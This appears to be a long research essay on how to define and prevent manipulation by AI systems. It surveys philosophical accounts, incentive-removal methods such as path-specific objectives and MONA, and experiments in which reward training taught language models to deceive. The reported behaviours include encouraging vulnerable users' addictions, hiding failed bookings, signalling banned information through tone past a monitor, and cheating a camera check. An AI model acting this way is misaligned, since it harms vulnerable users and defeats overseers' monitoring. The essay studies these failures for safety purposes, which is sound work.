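The simplest rule forbids a system to aim at changing anyone's beliefs, wishes or choices. It needs no standard for telling good changes from bad ones, but Carroll and colleagues object that it rules out the mathematics tutor in their example. The rule could exempt explanation, but Armstrong, who made the argument about low-impact AI, doubts that it would then still prevent manipulation.

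Armstrong imagines a well-meaning AI, cleverer than its listener, with something important to tell them. It will simplify, leave out details (some of them arguably relevant) and stress whatever helps the listener follow. A skilled manipulator would do the same. Requiring the AI to tell the truth does not separate explanation from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes, and Armstrong thinks a speaker can manipulate even with the whole truth, by choosing the order of the facts. The only difference he can find is that explanation leaves the listener with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and a developer who rewards an AI for producing it gives the AI a reason to aim at a particular state of mind, which the rule forbids.

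One commenter replied that by this reasoning teachers manipulate their students, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Another suggested testing whether the listener can now predict things correctly. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so distinguishing teaching from manipulation requires some values as well as a test. The commenters are right that exams work, but exams measure how well a pupil has learned the syllabus. They don't show whether the syllabus left out important information, and Armstrong was worried about that kind of selection.

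The commenter who raised the example of teachers also suggested that developers could define explanation and forbid all other influence, much as in computer security, where a list of permitted actions is usually safer than a list of banned ones. For example, an AI could choose facts by their expected value to the user, given a rough model of what the user believes and wants. Armstrong agreed that explanation could be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define it in a way that excluded manipulation. He still thought banning certain extreme practices might help, and he expected an AI with values close to ours to manipulate less.

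A narrower rule would protect only what people ultimately want. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses one such rule in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on whether manipulation has a precise definition. Max Harms had proposed, as a stopgap, penalizing an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant ultimate values, not plans. The AI could say that a shop is closed, and so change someone's plan to go there, but it could not tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs, and so change how much the person cares about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection.

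The same distinction would work for a rule about aims, but Harms admits that such a rule would also discourage talking to people about the history of philosophy. The verifier would also need a detailed model of the listener. If someone stops eating pork after learning how farmers keep pigs, the verifier would have to know whether she acquired a new value or learned a fact that bears on a value she already had.

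### Explaining without caring what people conclude

Another approach lets an AI inform people freely as long as it has no preference about what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation quite well, but he rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to work out important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. An AI that was indifferent to what people believed afterwards would, in his view, explain badly. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer way to put the point. In doing so, the explainer is optimizing the listener's beliefs, which are entangled with the listener's desires. Byrnes limits the claim to new and unintuitive ideas and to brain-like AI, and declines to extend his conclusions to language models.

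The best reply in the comments on his essay distinguishes understanding an argument from accepting its conclusion. An AI that found strong evidence that some system is misaligned would keep working until people fully understood the evidence, then stop, even if some prejudice led them to dismiss it. This meets most of Byrnes's objection, since the AI still has every reason to notice confusion and clear it up. It does not meet Armstrong's, because an AI could help people understand three arguments on one side perfectly and never mention the others. To exclude this, the AI would have to aim at an understanding of all the relevant evidence, which requires someone to decide what is relevant.

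As another commenter observed, a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and he cannot tell by introspection that he differs from a well-informed expert. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects good aims to guarantee good results. It is less serious for an intent-based definition, because many people would call him mistaken and annoying but not a manipulator.

Another reply, from a commenter, is to test how much the outcome depends on who is listening. An AI that wanted everyone to favor a future full of pink ponies would tailor its arguments to each person, so an observer could predict where every conversation would end without knowing anything about the person. With honest counsel, the observer would need to know what the person was like. Developers could run this test on a varied sample of simulated listeners, whereas a worst-case guarantee must cover every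 possible listener. But the test suits questions of taste and value much better than questions of fact, because honest advisers often want everyone to reach the same factual conclusion. A pharmacist who warns about a dangerous combination of medicines hopes to convince every patient, and the mathematics tutor wants every student to conclude that seven eights are 56. The commenter accepted that well-advised people would sometimes converge on the same answer. He also saw that an AI could weaken the test by letting people's tastes decide between pink ponies and magenta mermaids.

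The most usable suggestion limits the purposes an explanation may serve. Its proposer would let an AI influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways, often without regard to what people later do with those beliefs. For example, an AI helping a company write the document that sets out how its models should behave may help the staff understand the considerations, but it should not frame the discussion to get a different document. If it thinks the obvious reading of a passage would turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining why. The proposer concedes that such an AI would sometimes do worse work. But the suggestion keeps the aim of being understood, which Byrnes needs, and restricts only the further aims behind it.

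A speaker's further aims can matter even when the explanation is faultless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* retells a case by the philosopher Moti Gorin. James, who will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, knows that Jacques believes in God and would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. James's plan depended on Jacques reasoning well, so if this is manipulation, as Gorin thinks, no test of how well Jacques understood the arguments will detect it.

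### Worse informed or worse off

The saver who bought the worse fund after seeing an accurate record of the better one is a problem for the view that a manipulator is someone who aims to leave the listener worse informed. The example is adapted from a reply to Armstrong by the researcher whose question had prompted his argument. The original uses a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. As in the saver's case, the estimated average payouts are 1 and 2, the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, and each estimate has a variance of 1.

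Suppose that individual payouts also have a variance of 1, and that an adviser shows the listener n payouts from the second arm, which average 2/3. By Bayes's rule the listener's estimate for that arm becomes

(2 + 2n/3) / (1 + n).

After three payouts this is exactly 1, level with the first arm. After four it is 0.93, so the listener switches to the first arm and loses 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per play on average. Meanwhile, the listener's estimates become more accurate overall, as the sum of their squared errors falls from about 2.03 at the start towards 0.25 as the record of the second arm grows. An adviser who shows only this record makes the listener better informed by any ordinary measure, except that the listener now ranks the arms in the wrong order.

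The suggestion that an AI choose facts by their expected value to the user does not help either. According to another comment in the same exchange, this value depends on the listener's own beliefs, and by those beliefs free information never has a negative expected value. So the listener would happily agree to see the record. Only someone who already knows the true payouts can tell that seeing it will do harm.

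A rule against aiming to leave people worse off doesn't cover an adviser who earns a commission on the first arm, even though the listener loses money. The adviser wants the listener to play that arm, and would want it just as much if it were the better one. The loss of 1/6 is a side effect of his plan, like the destruction of Alice's car in the garage fire. The rule does cover the owner of the machines, who aims at the loss because he keeps whatever the players lose, and someone who aims at it out of spite.

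The adviser on commission aims to make the listener believe that the first arm pays better, which he knows is false. Carroll and colleagues report wide agreement that deception involves intending to cause a belief that one thinks false. A ban on that aim covers this adviser, even though every figure he shows is true. It does not cover an adviser who merely lacks figures for the other arm, so here the verdict does depend on purpose. The ban also needs no outside standard of good reasoning, because it refers only to what the system believes about the machines and the listener. However, it does not cover James, who may well have believed his own arguments, or someone who gets his way by nagging.

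How much harm the record does depends on the listener. If the first arm's payouts average 1/2, a listener who keeps playing and learning will lower their estimate for it below 2/3 after three plays, having lost about half a unit in total. A saver who buys a fund and never looks at it again keeps losing. A listener who had started with an estimate of 0.6 for the first arm would never have switched. Any rule about leaving people worse off has to draw on facts like these, or on the system's beliefs about them.

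Harm is a poor guide to manipulation in other ways too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who manipulates a friend into not sending a text that would revive an abusive relationship. This may be justified, but most people would still think it better to persuade the friend with reasons, which suggests that something is wrong with the manipulation even when its aim is kind. Conversely, one of Armstrong's commenters considers telling someone a truth that only makes them sadder. That leaves the person worse off but does not seem much like manipulation.

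### Faulty states of mind

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed a broader account, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This account covers someone who makes you feel guilty when you have no reason to, which a ban on causing false beliefs would not.

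Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle's early account and a similar one by Claudia Mills use the influencer's own, so a manipulator tries to produce what he himself regards as a fault. Jason Hanna uses objective ideals, and Anne Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. If a verifier used the system's own ideals, it would need no outside account of good reasoning, and the sincere conspiracy theorist would count as mistaken rather than manipulative. But a system with lax ideals could pass easily. Byrnes has a similar fear. He says that people who become good at predicting and steering others mostly make full use of the skill and think of it as inspiration or charismatic leadership. An advanced AI that wanted not to manipulate anyone might likewise come to regard its own influence as helpful counsel. Objective ideals would remove this loophole, but someone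 would have to write them down.

### Exploiting weak reasoning

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum focus on the manipulator's method, which is to influence people's decision-making intentionally and covertly by targeting and exploiting its weaknesses. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that much manipulation is open. Parents know what a teenager who nags for a new phone is trying to do, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. But a definition can include exploiting weaknesses without requiring secrecy. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

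A related idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, but Noggle finds it hard to give this idea the right scope. If bypassing reason means involving no deliberation at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, the definition leaves out most everyday manipulation, including guilt trips and peer pressure. Defining it as any non-rational influence would count graphic warnings about smoking, moral appeals to imagine yourself in another person's place, and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Treating some appeals to emotion as rational would help, but one would then have to say which ones, which is more or less the original question.

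One can make the idea of exploiting a weakness fairly exact, at least for beliefs, with the earlier example of the reader who mistakes two reports of one study for two studies. The study again has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the reader's belief in the claim should rise from 0.5 to 0.75, however many reports there are. A seller that gains more the more strongly the reader believes the claim must decide whether to send a second report.

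| Reader | Belief after one report | Belief after two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Treats each report as a new study | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Does the same, but gives each report too little weight | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The last reader gives each report a likelihood ratio of √3, or about 1.73, so two reports together have the effect that one should have had.

One might say that a seller exploits weak reasoning if it would have no reason to send the message to someone who reasoned correctly and it expects the message to take the reader further from the warranted belief. The second condition is needed because good teachers also repeat a point to someone who gave it too little weight the first time. Under the first condition alone, the seller would be exploiting both of the other readers, since only they respond to the second report. Under both conditions, it exploits the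 reader who overcounts but not the one who underweights.

The test uses a model of how a reader ought to respond and the system's own model of how this reader will respond. As with Definition 13, a reader's extreme credulity affects the verdict only if the system expected it.

A standard of good reasoning also helps in judging choices that no speaker can avoid. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The surgeon must put one of the figures first, and some writers conclude that choosing between them on purpose is not manipulative. Noggle replies that a man on a crowded underground train is bound to bump into people, but this does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. A chatbot faces the surgeon's choice in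 every answer, because every answer has some order and emphasis. A rule about effects would need a threshold for how much influence from framing is too much, while a rule about aims would depend on why the system chose the framing. If it chose the framing because patients reason badly about percentages, that would count as exploitation.

Probability theory doesn't determine how guilty someone should feel, though, or how much attention a risk deserves. The developer needs a fuller account of good judgment to answer those questions, and Armstrong's point about religious objections to secular schools applies to any such account.

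### Manipulators who do not aim to manipulate

All these definitions require the manipulator to aim at something objectionable, even if only by somebody else's standard. Some philosophers think manipulators need no such aim. Carroll and colleagues report Marcia Baron's argument that a person can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so. It is enough to intend some result and be reckless about how one gets it. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and for what ends one tries to influence others. An example of the opposite vice is failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home. Noggle finds this account instructive about the manipulator's frame of mind but doubts that it separates manipulation from other excesses such as coercion.

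Kate Manne makes a related point about people who don't know their own motives. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she would like. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and it is natural to call them manipulative, but Joan doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty. This is less of a problem for a formal definition of intent than for the everyday one, because Definition 13 does not depend on what an agent would say about itself. If Joan would stop giving presents once her relatives were going to feel guilty anyway, their guilt was part of her reason, whether she knew it or not. Baron's reckless influencer is harder to accommodate, because he may not be aiming for any particular state of mind in his target.

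Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, develops this thought into a definition he calls the indifference view. Manipulation is influence aimed at some goal, where the influencer does not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the target. Manipulators may still plan with great care, which is why Klenk dropped his earlier word for the view, "carelessness". In one of his examples, also from Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win the election. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, since she would use any other method that worked better.

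Klenk wants to cover machines and websites without first settling whether they have intentions, so he requires only that the influence have a function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers locked in, even if no particular designer intended it. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of holding users' attention, and it selects extremist videos without regard to whether they give the user any reason to watch. Similarly, a fraudster who uses AI to write a distressing message wants the money and doesn't care about deceiving anyone for its own sake.

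### Specifying indifference

Klenk's indifference view changes the verdict on the online shop's sales assistant. Under Definition 13, the assistant intended false urgency only when it sent the false warning. On the indifference view, it manipulates buyers even when it sends plain facts, because it sends them only to maximize sales. The version that sent the warning only because the warning was short also counts as manipulative on this view. Neither of these verdicts depends on who the buyers are or what the assistant believes about them.

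A developer can specify indifference to revealing reasons without a listener model, by looking only at how the system selects its messages. Testing for it is harder. Klenk suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one he would have chosen to reveal reasons. An assistant that wanted to reveal reasons would send plain facts, so an assistant that sends the false warning fails the test. But an assistant that sends plain facts passes even if it sends them only because they sell, which is still manipulation by Klenk's definition. A better test could vary the share of buyers the assistant believes are credulous, say from 10 to 30 to 90 per cent, and check whether it switches to the warning. An assistant that cared about revealing reasons would keep sending the facts. These listener models are only test conditions, so they need not describe actual customers.

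It is harder to say what reveals a reason without a model of the listener. A pharmacist may learn from a leaflet why two medicines should not be taken together, while a frightened patient learns nothing from it. Klenk lists the need to spell out this ideal of revealing reasons among his open problems. A system that sincerely tries to reveal reasons can work from its own best guess about the listener, and if a very credulous patient misunderstands, it has failed without being indifferent. A developer who instead required every message to reveal reasons to every listener would again be requiring a worst-case guarantee about effects.

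The larger problem is that Klenk's view is too broad. Noggle's example of dressing up for an interview counts against it too, since the candidate picks the suit because it makes a good impression, and one smart outfit is hardly a reason to hire anyone. Klenk worries that his view may count too many generative AI systems as manipulative. If a company trains a chatbot to produce whatever users rate highly, ratings explain its choice of words even when it gives a correct and helpful answer about medicines. On a strict reading, all its attempts to influence people are then manipulative, and the company would have to change what it trains the chatbot to do, because changing what the chatbot tells people would not help.

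## Removing the incentive to influence people

Klenk's view implies that some companies must change what they train their chatbots to do. Researchers who study causal diagrams had already reached a similar remedy through different reasoning. If a system would gain nothing by changing what people believe or want, a developer doesn't have to check whether it intends to. But the system may still change their beliefs or desires by accident, and whether that is safe depends on the people affected.

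### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made the idea of such a gain precise with structural causal influence models, the diagrams with equations that Definition 13 also uses. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine how often the user clicks. Clicks are the system's utility. To find out whether opinions are useful to the system, imagine a user who sees its usual posts but holds the opinions that some other posts would have given him. If the expected number of clicks is then different, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. More generally, it has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

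EU(X as it would be under some decision d) ≠ EU,

where d acts on the utility only through X. The incentive is "instrumental" because controlling opinions is a means of getting clicks.

The diagram alone shows whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X, meaning that some choice of equations and probabilities produces it, if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through X. The listener model is one of those equations, so if no such path runs through a user's opinions, the system has no incentive to change them, however the user responds to posts. If the diagram is right, this guarantee covers even the most credulous listener without requiring the system to stay silent.

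In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir users up. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model, not for actual clicks. The user's actual opinions then have no effect on the reward, but the system is still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like. The model must predict the clicks of the user as he originally was. If it were trained on people already changed by earlier posts, the effect of those posts would again influence the reward, so Everitt and colleagues propose training it to predict how each post would do if offered alone.

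The guarantee covers incentives but not side effects. If a user's opinions don't affect the utility, there is no instrumental control incentive, but every optimal policy might still push those opinions in the same direction. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general method. They start with parts of the world that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these parts delicate. Rewards are easier to write for other parts, such as bandwidth use, since a video service may know exactly what bandwidth costs.

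The method has four steps.

1. The developer divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S.
2. The developer picks a default action, ā, and assumes some policy for the system's later actions.
3. The developer estimates the default course of Z, meaning how it would develop after ā.
4. Training scores each possible action a by the reward it would bring if S responded to a while Z followed its default course.

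The ordinary score for an action a is U(a, Z), where Z takes the value it would have under a. The path-specific score instead uses the value Z would have under ā. Changing Z therefore cannot improve an action's path-specific score, so the agent has no incentive to influence Z. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe such an agent as not intending to affect the delicate state, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense of intent.

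A system with a path-specific objective doesn't try to change the user's preferences or to preserve them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a system penalized for changing people, by contrast, has a reason to stop a user from developing new interests, because those would take the user away from the baseline.

### The barging example

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

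| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. If the designers had thought to subtract 11 for barging, the same behaviour would score −1. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person follows the default course and stays where they are, so barging doesn't open the short path in its calculations. It takes the long path and earns 1, with or without the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a penalty would be enough in such a simple case, but their method is for cases where nobody knows what to penalize.

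They also tried an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time. It occasionally barges by accident, and then takes the short path because the person is already in the river. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. They present this behaviour as a strength, because the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. But its objective gives it no reason to pull the person out of the river.

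A chatbot built this way would have no reason to correct a user it had accidentally misled. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a related gap in a chatbot that is rewarded for keeping people talking and may be told to shut down. A path-specific objective can remove its incentive to influence that instruction, but gives it no incentive to inform the person properly before they decide. They therefore define good behaviour partly by its results, requiring among other things that the person ask for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them. This definition is easier to test than intent because it doesn't require access to the system's internals. However, whether a system meets it depends on the particular human, so the differences between listeners matter again.

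### Estimating the default course

The developer has to estimate how a person's beliefs or preferences would have developed under the default action, which requires a model of the listener. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt prefer to simulate the person's response to some trustworthy policy. If that is too hard, the developer can use a rule of thumb for how such preferences usually change, or assume they stay as they are now. Even the last option requires measuring the person's current preferences, and psychological states are difficult to measure.

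An inaccurate estimate doesn't restore the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's actions. This is an advantage over effect-based guarantees, where an error in the listener model can invalidate the proof. Errors do make the system less useful, because it chooses messages to suit the estimated listener rather than the real one. Even with a perfect estimate, the system loses some usefulness. For example, if a mathematics tutor's designers treat the student's beliefs as delicate, the tutor has no incentive to teach.

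A developer can't generally find the path-specific score by experiment either, except for effects within a single time step. Suppose a recommendation makes a user spend more time on an app. The extra time belongs to the robust state and brings in revenue, but it also changes the user's tastes. To score the recommendation, the developer needs to know the revenue from a user who spent the extra time but has the tastes of someone who didn't. No experiment can produce such a user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that the score can be computed in a simulation, where the designer controls the equations, and that further assumptions sometimes give bounds on it in other settings.

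Carroll and colleagues raise a different objection, with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing to pursue it, and he would hate being one. If an assistant is scored by the preferences Derek would have had without it, it scores best by encouraging him to write, which makes him stop wanting to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him, because every optimal policy changes how his preferences develop. Under Everitt's narrower definition, the change in his preferences is a side effect, because the assistant would score just as well without it. Both descriptions are correct, and the assistant's policy leaves Derek unhappy whichever definition is used.

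### The recommender simulation

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how a system can acquire an incentive to change its users even when the developer seems to have ruled that out. The paper distinguishes an incentive that is present, meaning that some behaviour would improve performance, from one that is revealed, meaning that the learning algorithm can detect it. A recommender that learns only from its current prediction gets no credit for making users more predictable later, so that incentive stays hidden.

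The incentive to influence people can be revealed by population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. A learner whose users have become predictable scores well and gets copied, even if it never planned to change them. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner predicts two numbers, and a bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict afterwards. Ordinary learners almost never exploited this, but large populations of learners often did.

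Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news service, where showing people a topic makes them more interested in it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so it would not benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

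Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied path-specific objectives to this simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and ran it for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if preferences had followed a default course. In the three defaults they tried, preferences stayed as they were at the start, developed as they would under random recommendations, or shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic.

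All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the researchers designed the simulated users to always become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they show the same topics repeatedly. Since the users' response was built in, we can't infer from the results how quickly real people's preferences drift. The results do show that removing the incentive can leave much of the influence in place.

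### Stability and the vulnerable user

Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right places but not if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions.

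They do not claim to have proved stability, and they call proving it "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They reason that if a deliberate action can easily harm a state, the same action would harm it when performed for some other purpose, so any manipulable state is unstable under at least some natural behaviour. Their example is a user for whom the most interesting content, given his current views, also happens to radicalize him.

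This invented example shows what the method does for such a user. A service shows one video on each of two evenings, and its reward is the number watched. Ann and Ben each watch a mild video with probability 0.6. At first, Ann watches an extreme video with probability 0.5 and Ben with probability 0.7. Seeing one extreme video raises the probability of watching another to 0.9 for both, while mild videos change nothing. The path-specific score holds their tastes at the starting values.

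| User and type of score | Extreme video twice | Mild video twice | Service shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, ordinary | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 1.2 | Extreme |
| Ann, path-specific | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.2 | Mild |
| Ben, ordinary | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | 1.2 | Extreme |
| Ben, path-specific | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 1.2 | Extreme |

The method protects Ann, because the ordinary service would have shown her extreme videos to change her tastes. It does not protect Ben, who already liked such videos. The service still radicalizes him, even though it has no incentive to do so.

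The guarantee that a system has no incentive to change people holds for every listener, but a developer who wants to conclude that the system won't harm them must also assume that its side effects won't. That assumption is false for some vulnerable users, whose state is delicate but not stable, meaning that side effects can harm them. Requiring the assumption to hold for every conceivable listener would bring back the problem of the most credulous one. Researchers can test whether it holds for most real users, but that leaves out the users who most need protection.

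Ward, Everitt and colleagues accept that path-specific objectives do not prevent echo chambers and filter bubbles, and suggest combining them with other techniques. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on influence whether or not the system aims at it. They cap both the total shift in a person's preferences over a period and the shift in any single step, measured against a baseline policy. These limits would protect Ben if they were tight enough. But they are effect-based, so they require a model of how the listener responds to both the system's actual policy and the baseline, and a very impressionable user could reach the limit after one ordinary message.

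### Short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Later researchers have looked for ways to remove incentives without estimating a default course. An obvious one is to train a system to maximize only its immediate reward. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, influencing Bob is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead, because later rewards have to outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues show that this does not work for all influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon shows it and one with a longer horizon might not. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

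Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer. The overseer approves actions according to how useful it predicts they will be later, and the system receives this approval as part of its immediate reward, whatever actually happens. Using the path test, they prove that the system has a control incentive on its current state and reward, including the approval, but not on later states or rewards.

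In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still used nationality. For example, it described identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely objected. With MONA, rewriting the application earned no credit for the later decision, and nationality stopped affecting decisions.

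The problem returned when Farquhar and Varma's team based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make a decision, then rewarded the summary according to the result. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which swayed the frozen copy. The frozen copy was in effect a listener, and rewarding summaries based on its reaction restored the incentive to influence it.

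MONA also leaves an incentive to impress whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and Varma's team say it cannot prevent sycophancy, where a single flattering answer earns a high rating. If the approver is the user, the system has as much incentive as before to influence the user within a single answer. If the approver is someone else, the system has an incentive to influence that person instead. They may be less credulous than the user, but a good judge requires training and pay.

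A small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), had difficulty replacing the perfect judge with a realistic one. It used another of the original experiments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original team's released results, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and never with MONA and perfect approval. Heath replaced perfect approval with a simple learned judge. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents very briefly, mostly with one random seed each, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

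### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and propose a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. They require its training to be "consequence-invariant", which means nothing that happens after the system answers can affect its training. The predictor can forecast that an answer will alarm someone, but alarming them does not improve its score. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends such a predictor as part of a larger system that also has independent checks.

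Bengio and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption, which resembles stability, is that a predictor could cause the harm only by making many coordinated errors, which would not happen by chance and which training does not favour. This is plausible for an elaborate plot to deceive the predictor's overseers, but much less so for misleading a credulous patient, which may take only one badly worded answer. Bengio and colleagues' result excludes harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

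The design also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds with no answer. This could protect the patient, and because the guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, it does not have to account for every conceivable listener. But it would detect the danger only if those estimates reflected how this patient is likely to read the answer.

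## Experiments where optimization produces manipulation

An incentive is worth removing only if it would otherwise change what a system does. The recommender simulations showed that such an incentive changes the behavior of systems that choose among topics. A language model can also flatter, reassure or lie, but it usually starts with some training against doing harm. Several groups have rewarded language models for approval, sales or votes, without asking them to manipulate anyone, and recorded what the models learned.

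### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on the reactions of simulated users. In most settings the same model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made the model's replies more like those in the thumbs-up conversations and less like those in the thumbs-down ones. The researchers then repeated the process with new conversations.

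"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes experiments in four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to drink, gamble or steal, and rewarded it for supporting that urge. In the second, a booking tool always failed, and users who could not see the failure disliked being told about it. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it. In the fourth, users asked political questions and liked answers that agreed with them.

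Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging addictions, confirming bookings that had failed and leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved worse after training.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues next made only some users, the vulnerable ones, respond this way. The chatbot received notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else. The online shop's assistant likewise gained from hurrying credulous buyers once it could recognize them, however rare they were.

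Further tests, in which half the users were vulnerable, changed the clues the model could use to identify them. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others, so about one in five of the harmful conversations was with someone who would not reward it. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are, as they would for a system that weighs a likely gain against a likely loss.

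### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The benchmarks were a poor guide to this behaviour, since sycophancy and toxicity scores often did not change after training on user feedback, and they matched the original model's scores when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

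They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from claiming success, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this, even though it had been told that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

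### What the model wrote about its reasons

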